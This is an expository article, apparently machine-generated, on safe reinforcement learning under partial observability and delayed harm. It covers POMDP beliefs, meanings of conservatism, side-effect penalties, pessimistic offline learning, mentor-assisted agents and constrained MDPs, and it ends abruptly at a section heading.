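# Safe reinforcement learning with hidden state and delayed harm: what caution costs and whether side-effect penalties help

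## What do "safe", "conservative" and "partly observed" mean for a learning agent?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Everything it acts on is called the environment. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, calculated by a rule that a designer writes. If the rule leaves out a harm, the agent has no incentive to avoid it. Safe reinforcement learning tries to keep such agents from doing damage. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines it as learning to maximise expected reward in problems where the system must also perform reasonably well or respect safety constraints during training, after deployment or both.

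This definition covers both a robot that must not crash while it practises and a finished controller that must not wreck a factory. Achieving one kind of safety does not guarantee the other. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) point out in *Conservative Agency* that an agent can avoid every irrecoverable mistake in training and still learn to behave very badly if its reward is wrong. Both kinds of safety are harder to achieve because the agent often cannot see everything that makes an action dangerous, and because the damage, or the news of it, may come long after the action.

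### States, rewards and values

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a) and a discount factor γ. A state describes the situation at one moment in enough detail that knowing the past would not improve a prediction of what comes next. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. If the agent sees the state, its policy can assign each state an action or a probability distribution over actions.

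The agent tries to maximise its expected return, which is the discounted sum of its rewards:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor, γ, is a number below 1 that multiplies a reward or penalty once for every step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a penalty of 100 that is ten steps away counts as about 35 now. At γ = 0.99, it counts as about 90. The discounted sum of rewards also equals the total reward the agent would expect if the run had a 1 − γ chance of ending at every step (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998, *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*). An agent with γ = 0.9 therefore plans as if it expected about ten more steps, however long it has already been running.

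The value function V(s) gives the return that the agent can expect from state s onward under a particular policy. The Q-value fixes the next action as well, and assumes that the agent follows the policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over the possible next states s′

In each state, the best policy takes the action with the highest optimal Q-value, even if another action would bring more immediate reward. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a drone that serves phone users as a flying base station. Hovering over a crowd brings the most immediate reward, but when the battery is low, flying to the charger can have the higher Q-value. Q-learning, a standard training method, estimates Q-values from experience and does not need the transition probabilities in advance.

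### When the agent cannot see the state

An agent's sensors often don't reveal the whole state. In another of Bista's examples, identical camera images can come from states with different speeds, so the same action leads to different places. The partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models such cases by adding a set of observations and a function O(o | s′, a), which gives the probability of observation o when action a has led to state s′. The agent receives only o, not s′.

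Kaelbling and colleagues use a toy problem whose consequences are easy to compute. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the door to the prize gives a reward of 10, and opening the door to the tiger gives a penalty of 100. After the agent opens either door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a random door. The agent can also listen, which gives a penalty of 1 and correctly indicates the tiger's side 85% of the time.

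The agent's belief b is a probability for each possible state, given everything it has done and observed. Bayes' rule turns the old belief into a new one after each step:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × [Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)] ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum over old states s updates the old belief for the effects of the action. O then weights each state by how likely the observation is in that state, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. Listening does not move the tiger, so the sum leaves the belief unchanged here. The agent starts at 0.5 for each side. If it hears the tiger on the left, its belief in "left" becomes (0.85 × 0.5) ÷ (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85. A second sound from the left raises this to 0.85² ÷ (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97.

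| Sounds so far | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward for opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | −45 |
| left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| left, left | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| left, right | 0.50 | −45 |

A policy that uses only the latest observation fails here. The latest observation is "heard on the left" whether the agent has heard one such sound or two, but it should keep listening after one and can expect to gain by opening the door after two. A rule without memory must either open after a single sound, and lose 6.5 on average, or never open and lose 1 at every step. Acting on the most likely state does no better, because it also means opening after one sound.

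The policy therefore has to depend on the history, but it can do so through the belief, because a correctly computed belief keeps everything in the history that affects future reward. Kaelbling and colleagues use this fact to turn the hidden-state problem into an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs. In the discounted tiger problem, the best policy for an agent that starts with no idea where the tiger is is to listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If the agent hears the correct side only 65% of the time, it needs a lead of five.

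All of this assumes that the agent models its own senses correctly. Suppose it takes its hearing to be 85% reliable when it is really 65%. At a lead of two, it will compute a 0.97 probability that the door is safe and open it. The true probability is about 0.78, and the expected result is a loss of nearly 15.

Exact planning with beliefs also takes a great deal of computation. When the agent sees the state, standard methods find the best policy in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the partly observed version is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, including all the NP-complete problems. They also found that a controller that runs efficiently most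 likely does not exist, even if the designer can use unlimited computation beforehand. When the number of steps has no fixed limit, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a good enough policy exists, a result that *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* attributes to Madani and colleagues (1999). Agents in realistic environments use approximate beliefs or a compressed memory of their history, and the resulting errors affect their estimates of danger.

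### Four meanings of "conservative"

A conservative policy gives up some expected reward to make harm less likely or less severe. The agent that listens twice before opening a door is careful but not conservative, because listening raises its expected reward and a plain reward-maximiser would do the same. Researchers use "conservative" for at least four ways of trading reward for safety, and the tiger problem shows how they differ.

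- Staying within a cost limit. The agent receives a cost signal beside its reward, and maximises return while keeping the expected discounted cost below a threshold. If no opening may carry more than a 1% risk of meeting the tiger, a lead of two sounds is too little (3%) and a lead of three is enough (about 0.5%).
- Assuming the worst about unknowns. The agent picks the policy with the best worst case, however unlikely that case may be. If it knows only that its hearing is between 65% and 85% reliable, it plans for 65% and waits for a lead of five. If it guards against the worst outcome as well, it never opens a door, because no run of sounds rules the tiger out.
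- Weighting bad outcomes more than the average does. The agent may subtract a charge for the variance of its return, or judge a policy by its conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. Counting the tiger as −1,000 instead of −100 raises the belief that justifies opening a door, with one decision left, from 0.90 to about 0.99.
- Staying close to inaction. The agent pays a penalty for moving the world away from where it would have been had the agent done nothing. Listening leaves the doors and the tiger alone and so goes free. Opening a door changes things, and can incur the penalty even when the prize is behind it.

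García and Fernández treat cost limits, worst-case planning and risk weighting as separate criteria. Turner and colleagues use "conservative agency" to mean staying close to inaction. Designers can also combine these criteria. For example, *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) gives the standard cost limit and notes that CVaR can replace the expected cost, so that the limit applies to the high-cost tail.

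How much reward the agent gives up depends heavily on the problem. García and Fernández reproduce a 1994 example of Heger's with two policies. One has an average return of 311 and a worst case of 44, while the other has an average and a worst case of 310 (each figure plus 2γ). Worst-case planning chooses the second policy, which gives up 1 unit of average return to raise the worst case by 266. In the tiger problem, an agent following the same principle gives up every prize it could have won.

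### Side effects and the penalised reward

A cost limit requires somebody to say in advance what counts as a cost. According to *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), rewarding an agent for making a widget may be easy, but penalising the many bad things it could do along the way is hard. This difficulty is the argument for a general penalty on side effects, which are changes to the environment that the task does not require. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) give the standard illustration in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. An agent has to get from one point to another as fast as possible, and a vase stands on the shortest path. Walking into the vase breaks it, and going round it takes slightly longer. They contrast this with an agent making an omelette, which has to break eggs to complete its task.

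The general form of the remedy is

reward − λ × penalty

where λ, the penalty weight, sets how much a unit of penalty counts against a unit of reward. In the version of Krakovna and colleagues, who write β for the weight, the penalty at each step measures how far the state that the agent has reached deviates from a baseline state. The baseline may be the state that would have come about had the agent done nothing, and "doing nothing" means an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

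An invented example shows how the penalty weight λ works. Suppose the short path is worth 10, the detour is worth 9, and breaking the vase counts as a deviation of 1. The agent takes the detour if λ is above 1. Suppose also that making an omelette is worth 10, not making one is worth 0, and breaking the eggs counts as a deviation of 1. The agent makes the omelette if λ is below 10. With λ between 1 and 10, it therefore avoids breaking the vase and still makes the omelette. A strict ban on irreversible change would forbid the omelette however much it was worth, which is why Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty to a constraint.

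However, the penalty term treats the vase and the eggs alike. Only the task reward distinguishes them, so an agent would break the vase if it gained enough by doing so. Too large a penalty weight, λ, can instead stop the agent from doing its task. Turner and colleagues' method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. In their small test worlds, reaching the goal earned 1 and incurred a penalty of exactly λ, and with λ above 1 the agent never finished the task. They suggest loosely interpreting λ as how wrong the designer suspects the reward to be.

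### Three kinds of delay

In the example so far, the vase breaks on contact. Krakovna and colleagues also give an example of delayed harm, in which an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase breaks two steps later, when it reaches the end. Right after the action the vase is still intact, so a penalty based only on its current state does not register any damage.

With a delayed penalty, the vase may break at once, but its owner finds the pieces in the evening, and the negative reward reaches the agent after hundreds of unrelated actions. The agent then has to work out which action caused the penalty. Bista lists such delayed feedback among the reasons reinforcement learning is harder than learning from labelled examples.

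With delayed specification, the agent learns its true objective only after it has begun to act. Turner and colleagues describe writing a reward function as a repeated game in which the designers supply a reward, the agent optimises it, and the designers correct the reward when they notice what has gone wrong. If the agent has already broken a machine that the corrected task requires, it can no longer do that task.

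All three problems can occur in a single accident, which is perhaps why they are easy to confuse, but a remedy for one may do nothing for another. With a good forecast of the belt's motion, the agent can foresee the delayed harm before it lets go of the vase, but the forecast is of little use if the agent hasn't yet learned that anyone wants the vase intact. Instant reports of breakage would remove the delay in the penalty, but they would still come too late to save the first vase on the belt. Later sections therefore discuss the problems separately, beginning with the delayed penalty.

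## How cautious should an agent be about what it cannot see?

Suppose an agent can earn 10 by taking some action, unless a hazard that it cannot see is present. The hazard is there with probability 0.1, and acting then costs the agent H. The agent may also abstain, which earns 0, or pay 1 for a check that reveals the hazard, and then act only if the way is clear. The expected rewards are:

- acting directly: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × H = 9 − 0.1H
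- checking first: 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8
- abstaining: 0

The second line does not include H because an agent that checks never encounters the hazard. Checking is better than acting directly when H exceeds 10. If the agent cannot check, its best choice is to act when H is below 90 and abstain when H is above 90.

The value of information is the agent's expected reward with the information minus its expected reward without it. When the harm H is at most 90, a free check would raise the expected reward from 9 − 0.1H to 9, so the information is worth 0.1H. When H is above 90, the agent would abstain without the check, so the information is worth 9 however large H is. An agent that calculates correctly and can ignore what it learns cannot expect to lose by learning more, provided that checking itself does no harm.

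Real checks make mistakes. Suppose this one misses one hazard in five but never raises a false alarm. The agent now walks into the hazard with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so checking is worth 8 − 0.02H, and abstaining wins above H = 400. The same sums give the best choice for other checks at the same price:

| Hazards the check misses | Act directly | Check first | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | H below 10 | H above 10 | never |
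| 1 in 5 | H below 12.5 | H from 12.5 to 400 | H above 400 |
| 1 in 2 | H below 20 | H from 20 to 160 | H above 160 |
| no check available | H below 90 | – | H above 90 |

With poorer observation, inaction becomes the best choice at a smaller harm, but acting without checking is also best over a wider range of harms. At H = 50, an agent with a perfect check uses it and never meets the hazard, while an agent without one should act anyway and suffer the harm one time in ten. H is the harm as discounted at the time of the choice, so delaying a harm lowers H and further favours acting without checking.

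Repeating the check that misses one hazard in five can help if its errors are independent. An agent that checks again whenever the first result is clear loses an average of 1.92 in reward to checking and meets the hazard with probability 0.004, so the double check is worth 7.08 − 0.004H. That is better than a single check once H exceeds 57.5, and abstaining is best only above 1,770. If the check misses the same hazards every time, repeating it lowers the reward without reducing the risk.

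Like listening for the tiger, these choices are not conservative. Conservatism starts to matter when the agent does not know the probabilities.

### When the odds are unknown

Let H be 8, and suppose the agent knows only that the probability of a hazard, p, lies between 0.02 and 0.3. The agent can again use the perfect check, which reduces its reward by 1.

| True probability of a hazard | Act directly | Check first | Abstain |
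|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 9.64 | 8.8 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 4.6 | 6 | 0 |

The lowest values in the three columns are 4.6, 6 and 0. A worst-case agent chooses the action with the highest of these, so it checks. Compared with acting directly, checking earns 0.84 less per episode if the true probability is 0.02, 0.2 less if it is 0.1, and 1.4 more if it is 0.3.

A Bayesian agent averages over its uncertainty, so it needs only the mean of its belief about p. It should check when that mean is above 0.125. If it thinks every value between 0.02 and 0.3 is equally likely, its mean is 0.16, so it checks too. The two agents choose differently when the mean is below 0.125 and the top of the range is above it.

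The agent also learns how common hazards are by checking, so this kind of caution can decrease over time. Suppose the true probability of a hazard, p, is 0.1. After 100 checks that find 10 hazards, a 95% confidence interval for p runs from about 0.055 to 0.174, and the worst-case agent keeps checking. After 1,000 checks that find 100 hazards, the upper end of the interval falls to about 0.12, and the agent starts to act directly.

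Without the check, and with H raised to 30, the worst-case agent does much worse. At p = 0.3, acting loses 2 on average, so the agent abstains. If the true probability is 0.1, it gives up an average gain of 6 per episode. It also never learns the true probability, because only acting would reveal whether the hazard was there.

### Pessimism about fixed records

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns a policy from existing records, such as treatment histories or logs of human driving, and cannot try out actions itself. Researchers use it where experiments would be risky, slow or unethical. The records come from a behaviour policy, which is the rule the doctors or drivers were following, and the agent uses them to evaluate different policies.

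An action with few records can look good by luck. Suppose doctors gave one treatment 1,000 times, with an average result of 6, and another 4 times, with an average of 8. If single results have a standard deviation of 5, the standard error is about 0.16 for the first average and 2.5 for the second. An agent that picks the highest average chooses the second treatment. Over many rarely tried actions, it will systematically pick those with the luckiest results. In a problem with several steps, the error spreads because the Q-value of an action includes the estimated value of the state it leads to.

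A pessimistic method ranks actions by a lower confidence bound, a number that the true value exceeds with high probability. If the bound is set two standard errors below the average, the first treatment scores about 5.7 and the second scores 3, so the agent stays with the first, which is well tried.

A short argument shows what this buys. Write J for the true value of a policy and L for its lower bound, and assume that all the bounds hold. The agent chooses the policy with the highest L. Then

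J(chosen) ≥ L(chosen) ≥ L(best) = J(best) − [J(best) − L(best)]

The first step holds because L is a lower bound, and the second because the agent chose the policy with the highest lower bound. The agent therefore falls short of the best policy by no more than the uncertainty about the best policy. Uncertainty about the other policies does not add to this limit. According to *Pessimism in the Face of Confounders* (Lu, Min and colleagues, 2022), earlier guarantees required records that covered every policy under consideration, whereas pessimistic methods need records that cover only the best one. Without any such condition, the number of records needed can grow exponentially.

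An agent may not have to be pessimistic to do well. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) presents NEUBAY, a Bayesian method without deliberate pessimism. It trains policies that depend on the history, so the agent can adapt once it is running. NEUBAY performs about as well as the leading conservative algorithms and sets new best results on 7 datasets. Much of its success comes from simulating far into the future inside the learned models. Most model-based methods keep these simulations short, but here the long ones reduced overestimation, which suggests that pessimism is not the only way to prevent it. The results are weaker evidence about rare disasters, which may hardly affect a method's overall performance and may be missing from the records.

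### Records made by someone who could see more

Lower confidence bounds protect the agent from errors caused by having too few records, but not from errors caused by misleading ones. Even plentiful records can mislead if the people who made them saw something they did not write down. Lu and colleagues give the example of a physician whose choice of treatment depends on the patient's mood and socioeconomic status, neither of which is recorded. Such a hidden influence on both the action and the outcome is called a confounder.

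The hazard example shows how large the error can be. Suppose H is 200 and the records come from an experienced operator who could see the hazard. The operator always acted when the way was clear and mistakenly acted in one of every hundred hazards. The average reward for acting in these records is about 9.8. For an agent that cannot see the hazard, the average reward for acting every time is 9 − 0.1 × 200 = −11. More records from the same operator would make the agent more confident in the 9.8 estimate without correcting it.

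Lu and colleagues correct for this with P3O (proxy variable pessimistic policy optimization), which uses two recorded observations as stand-ins for the hidden state. In the simplest case, these are the observation just before the action and the one at the time of the action. In the hazard example, they could be two photographs. The later photograph shows an existing hazard 80% of the time and shows a false one 10% of the time. The operator reacted to the hazard itself and never looked at the photographs.

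The method then looks for a bridge function, which assigns a number to each combination of action and later observation. Its average over the photographs that a given hidden state produces has to equal the value of acting in that state. If x is the number for a photograph that shows nothing and y the number for one that shows a hazard, then

0.9x + 0.1y = 10 (way clear)

0.2x + 0.8y = −200 (hazard present)

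so x = 40 and y = −260. Over all episodes, 83% of the later photographs show nothing and 17% show a hazard, and 0.83 × 40 − 0.17 × 260 = −11. This is the correct value of always acting, and the final average uses only things that are in the records.

The agent cannot write down those two equations directly, because it doesn't know which records had a hazard. Instead, it uses the earlier photograph to sort the records in which the operator acted into two groups. The groups contain different mixtures of clear and hazardous cases, and in each group the average of the bridge function must match the average reward. This again gives two equations for x and y. With several steps, the method solves for the last step first and works backwards.

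P3O is pessimistic because the records are finite and many bridge functions fit them almost equally well. It keeps every bridge function that fits within a set tolerance, finds the lowest value that any of them gives each policy, and chooses the policy whose lowest value is highest. Lu and colleagues prove that the shortfall from the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of recorded episodes, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. Their bound on the shortfall is larger when episodes are longer and when the behaviour policy more rarely did what the best policy would do.

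The conditions are demanding, though. If the photographs looked the same with and without a hazard, the two equations would have identical left-hand sides but right-hand sides of 10 and −200, so no bridge function could exist. In a problem with finitely many states, and for policies that react only to the current observation, a bridge function exists if the observations statistically distinguish all the hidden states, which requires at least as many kinds of observation as states. The method can therefore correct for a hazard that the agent sees badly, but not for one that has no effect on its observations.

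### Assuming the worst about whole histories

Lu and colleagues assume a hidden state that evolves by fixed rules within episodes that restart. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, drop both assumptions. Their agent acts in an environment that never restarts and whose next observation and reward may depend on the entire history, so nobody has to identify a state. The agent is a mathematical idealisation that ignores computation time.

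The agent starts with a countable collection of world-models, each of which gives probabilities for the next observation and reward after any history, and it updates its belief in each model by Bayes' rule. At every step it selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds β. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case expected discounted reward across these models.

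Suppose the probability of the hazard is 0.02, 0.1 and 0.3 under three models, and the agent gives them weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. With β = 0.85, the agent needs to consider only the first two models, whose weights sum to 0.9. The worst of them has p = 0.1, and at H = 8 the agent acts directly. With β = 0.95, it must include the third model, so it checks.

An agent like this has little reason to explore, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, either a human or a policy known to be safe. At each step, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, then calculates the value that mentor would achieve in that world. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, the mentor chooses the action. The agent also defers to the mentor whenever its worst-case value is 0, the lowest possible, since rewards lie between 0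 and 1.

With probability 1, the value of the agent's policy is at least as high as the mentor's in the long run, and the probability that the agent asks the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and another that earns ½. The agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

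The safety guarantee concerns events that have never happened before. Take any event E that the models are rich enough to detect, for instance an action that sets off a disaster. Cohen and Hutter imagine a twin of the true world-model that makes the same predictions until E happens and gives zero reward for ever afterwards. As long as E has not happened, no observation can count against the twin more than against the truth, so their relative weights stay fixed. If β is high enough, the twin is always among the models that the agent considers. Any plan that starts by causing E then has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent either finds something better or asks the mentor. The probability that it is ever the first to cause E is at most

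(1 − β) ÷ (the twin's initial weight)

The designers do not have to describe E or even to have thought of it. People also do not have to recognise the disaster when it happens, which matters a great deal for harm that appears late.

This caution has serious drawbacks. β has to be at least 0.99999999 to hold the probability to 1% when the twin starts with a weight of one in a million. Cohen and Hutter reply that a long initial period under the mentor's control would raise the weight of the true model before the agent takes over. They also assume that the agent's models include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and that real rewards never reach zero. Their performance results hold in the limit and give no bound for any finite time. The calculation is intractable except with very simple model classes. The agent also avoids unprecedented good events as firmly as bad ones, unless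 the mentor causes them first.

### Does pessimism end in paralysis?

An agent that considers every possibility can always find one in which acting is a disaster. Cohen and Hutter themselves cite 2003 experiments in which Gaskett found that extreme worst-case planning did more harm than good. In the hazard example, if the agent cannot rule out p = 1, then in the worst case a check loses 1 and finds a hazard every time. Abstaining loses nothing, so the agent abstains forever and learns nothing that might change its decision.

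One reply is to bound the set of models. In the worst case a perfect check is worth 9 − 10p, where p is the highest hazard probability in the range, so the agent is paralyzed only if it cannot rule out probabilities above 0.9, which would take extraordinary ignorance. A worse check lowers this threshold considerably. If the check misses one hazard in five and H = 100, its worst-case value is 9 − 30p, and the agent is paralyzed if it cannot rule out probabilities above 0.3.

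But the agent ignores any danger that only the excluded models predict. The agent with β = 0.85 avoided excessive caution by disregarding a model that had a one-in-ten chance of being right. Cohen and Hutter's safety guarantee may require a β so close to 1 that the agent excludes hardly any models. The bounded set then does little to prevent paralysis, and the agent has to rely on the mentor.

Whether paralysis does any harm depends on what would have happened without the agent. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes the value of not deploying the agent, called the baseline value, as the line between results that are merely less than ideal and results that are harmful. The usual reference points, the best and worst possible results, don't mark this line. A result that falls short of the best may still be a benefit, and the worst is what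 a capable and malicious agent would bring about, while the common worry is about damage done as a by-product.

In the hazard example, abstaining and having no agent both earn 0, so an idle agent does no harm. In other settings, an idle agent can be worse than no agent. Marklund and colleagues describe a small grid in which human activity keeps improving the situation as long as no agent is in charge. The baseline value there is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the initial state and 3.7 from later improvement. An agent that took over and always stayed put would get only the 4.1, so by their definition it would be harmful, although it had broken nothing. The same is true of an agent that freezes while driving a car or performing surgery.

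### Asking for help when mistakes are irreversible

The other reply to the paralysis objection is to let the agent ask for help. Most learning algorithms with performance guarantees try everything, on the assumption that good behaviour later can make up for any mistake. But if one untried action leads to high reward for ever, another leads to low reward for ever, and nothing tells them apart, reasoning cannot guarantee the right choice, so the agent needs access to someone who knows.

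*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that asking for help only rarely is not enough by itself. In the paper's model, an agent faces a long series of situations, and its payoff in each is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe at that step. The overall chance of survival is the product of these probabilities. The agent never observes them and learns only by asking a mentor what to do in the current situation.

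In general, an agent that asks its mentor questions at a rate that falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The proof places the situations on a line and divides it into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and knowing which action is safe in one section doesn't help the agent predict which is safe in the next.

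With a million situations, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections remain unexplored. The agent can only guess there, so it is wrong about 450,000 times. If risk changes as steeply as this construction allows, a wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, and the agent's chance of getting through all of them is about 1 in 77,000.

The solution is again a bounded set, this time of policies the mentor might be following. If the set is simple enough for an ordinary learning algorithm to learn when no catastrophe is possible, an agent with a mentor can learn it even when catastrophe is possible. The agent must know the set in advance. It also needs what Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation, meaning that advice given in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Formally, using the mentor's action from situation s′ in situation s changes the chance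 of safety by at most L times the distance between s and s′, for some constant L.

Their algorithm combines a standard learner with a familiarity test. The learner predicts what the mentor would do and occasionally asks the mentor at random to improve its predictions. Before following a prediction, the agent checks for a similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose the same action, and asks if it finds none. The learner keeps the number of mistakes small, and the test limits the harm from each one because the agent acts alone only near situations where it knows the mentor chose that action. Over a long enough run, the agent avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor, and the rate of questions falls to zero.

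*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to reward, because an agent could avoid every catastrophe and still achieve nothing. The agent acts in a Markov decision process that is never reset, where the number of states may be infinite and actions may be irreversible. Its shortfall is the difference between its total reward and what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so falling into a trap at the first step adds to the shortfall at every later step. The average shortfall per step and the rate at which the agent asks for help both go to zero.

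The share of steps on which the agent asks a question may fall slowly. For a run of T steps in a state space with n dimensions, the upper bound on the number of questions grows roughly as T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Leaving out constants and slower-growing factors, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 questions (3% of steps) in one dimension and about 530,000 (53%) in ten. In ten dimensions, it would fall to 1% of steps only after about 10⁴⁴ steps. A real agent might need far fewer questions. Plaut and colleagues suggest that a set of initial records could improve the bounds a lot, since the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space with questions. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

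So a pessimistic agent can still act, but it needs a practical source of information, which in these proofs is nearly always the mentor. A mentor who can see the hazard works like the check in the first example and is worth consulting under the same conditions. A mentor who cannot see it may still act safely out of habit, and the agent can copy that habit.

Hidden danger weakens the familiarity test most. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent sees the full state and can perfectly measure the distance between states. If the agent's observations do not reveal the hazard, a dangerous situation looks identical to a safe one in which it has already asked for help. The agent therefore measures the distance between them as zero and proceeds without asking.

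## How do safety constraints work when the state is hidden?

Asking for help in unfamiliar situations does not protect an agent from hazards that its observations fail to reveal. A designer can instead put a limit on the harm itself and let the agent maximise reward within that limit. The standard model for this is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost function c(s, a) and a limit d to the ordinary model. The agent has to

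maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ d

where V_r(π) and V_c(π) are the expected discounted sums of reward and cost under the policy π. The cost might be 1 for each collision and 0 otherwise.

Many methods fold the limit into the objective by means of the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) − λ × (V_c(π) − d)

Here λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is a penalty weight that training adjusts. Training repeatedly improves the policy for the combined reward r − λc and then updates the multiplier:

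λ ← max(0, λ + η × (V_c(π) − d))

where η is a small step size. The multiplier rises while the cost is over the limit and falls while it is under.

Suppose a robot can take a fast route with an expected reward of 10 and an expected cost of 8, or a slow route with a reward of 6 and no cost, and the limit on expected cost is 4. Its best policy is to choose each route with probability 1/2, which gives an expected reward of 8 at a cost of exactly 4. If training starts with the multiplier λ at 0 and a step size η of 0.05, λ climbs to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and then alternates between 0.4 and 0.6. The robot takes the fast route at 0.4 and the slow route at 0.6. In the long run its policies average a reward of 8 and a cost of 4, although every second policy breaks the limit.

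### Why large fixed penalties make agents too cautious

A fixed weight does not produce this result. The fast route is worth 10 − 8λ and the slow route is worth 6, so the robot always takes the fast route and breaks the limit when λ is below 0.5. When λ is above 0.5, it always takes the slow route and stays 4 units below the limit, giving up 2 units of reward unnecessarily. *Position* (2025) proves that in some problems every fixed weight leads to either a broken limit or an unnecessary loss of reward.

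A designer who mainly fears violations will choose a high weight. The agent is then penalized heavily for every unit of cost, including cost that the limit permits. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) gives the example of a robot that has to reach a rock on the far side of a pond. If the robot gains too much from avoiding the water, it stays well away from the pond and never reaches the rock.

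One remedy is to penalize only the cost above the limit. In the route example, any weight above 0.5 then makes the coin toss the best policy, because the robot gains nothing by going further below the limit. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) reports an experiment in which raising the penalty beyond the level that enforced the constraint mainly slowed training and hardly changed the result. However, real training uses noisy estimates, and a large weight can amplify their errors.

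In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) compared twelve methods on simulated robots with a cost limit of 25. On a task where a humanoid incurs cost for moving too fast, the penalty-based method IPO exceeded the limit, earning a reward of 6,270 at a cost of 30.4. EPO, also penalty-based, stayed well below the limit, earning 5,746 at a cost of 13.1. EPO adapts its penalty during training, so methods with fixed penalty weights are not the only ones that can be too cautious.

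Multipliers have a related weakness, because they lag behind the policy. While λ is small, the agent behaves unsafely, and by the time λ is large, the agent may need less restraint. CSPO adds a correction as soon as the cost exceeds the limit, and makes it stronger where changes to the policy have little effect on cost. On the humanoid task, it earned a reward of 6,497 at a cost of 18.0. On PointGoal, a navigation task, it earned 23.8 at a cost of 23.7, while an ordinary multiplier method earned 21.8 at a cost of 22.0, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

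A large penalty is less of a problem if the limit is zero and the agent can be certain of avoiding failure, since it then has no allowance to leave unused. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) explains that large enough failure penalties then give the same optimal policies as an outright ban. Its agents see the state, but an agent that can't see the state can seldom be certain of avoiding failure. In the tiger problem, a large enough penalty stops the agent from ever opening a door, just as worst-case planning does.

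### An average over the belief or a rule for every possible state

In a constrained POMDP, the expected cost of an action is its cost in each state, averaged over the agent's belief about which state it is in: C(b, a) = Σ b(s) c(s, a). A limit on this average lets the agent take a small risk of a large harm. A stricter constraint would require an action to be safe in every state the agent cannot rule out, however unlikely.

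In a grid of nine cells, for example, the agent is in the centre with probability 0.9 and one cell to the right with probability 0.1.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | empty | goal | pit |
| Middle | empty | agent (0.9) | agent (0.1) |
| Bottom | empty | pit | empty |

The agent moves one cell at a time, and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it is. It recognises the goal when it arrives. Falling into a pit has a cost of 1, and the limit on the expected cost is 0.2.

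| Move | Risk of a pit | Within the expected-cost limit? | Safe from both cells? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.1 | yes | no |
| Down | 0.9 | no | no |
| Left | 0 | yes | yes |
| Right | 0 | yes | yes |

The expected-cost limit rules out one move and the every-state rule rules out two. Under the expected-cost limit, the agent can go straight up, which takes it to the goal nine times in ten and into a pit otherwise. Under the every-state rule, it can go left, then up, and then right if it has not yet reached the goal. It never falls into a pit this way, but it usually needs three moves instead of one.

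Now suppose the agent also assigns a 0.001 probability to being in the bottom right corner. The expected-cost limit still removes only the downward move. The every-state rule now also removes the leftward move, because moving left from that corner leads into the lower pit. The agent can still reach the goal in five moves by going right, down, up, left and up. The first two moves put it in the bottom right corner wherever it started. If it cannot rule out the bottom left corner either, each of the four moves might end in a pit, and the agent has to stand still.

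### When an average permits self-destruction

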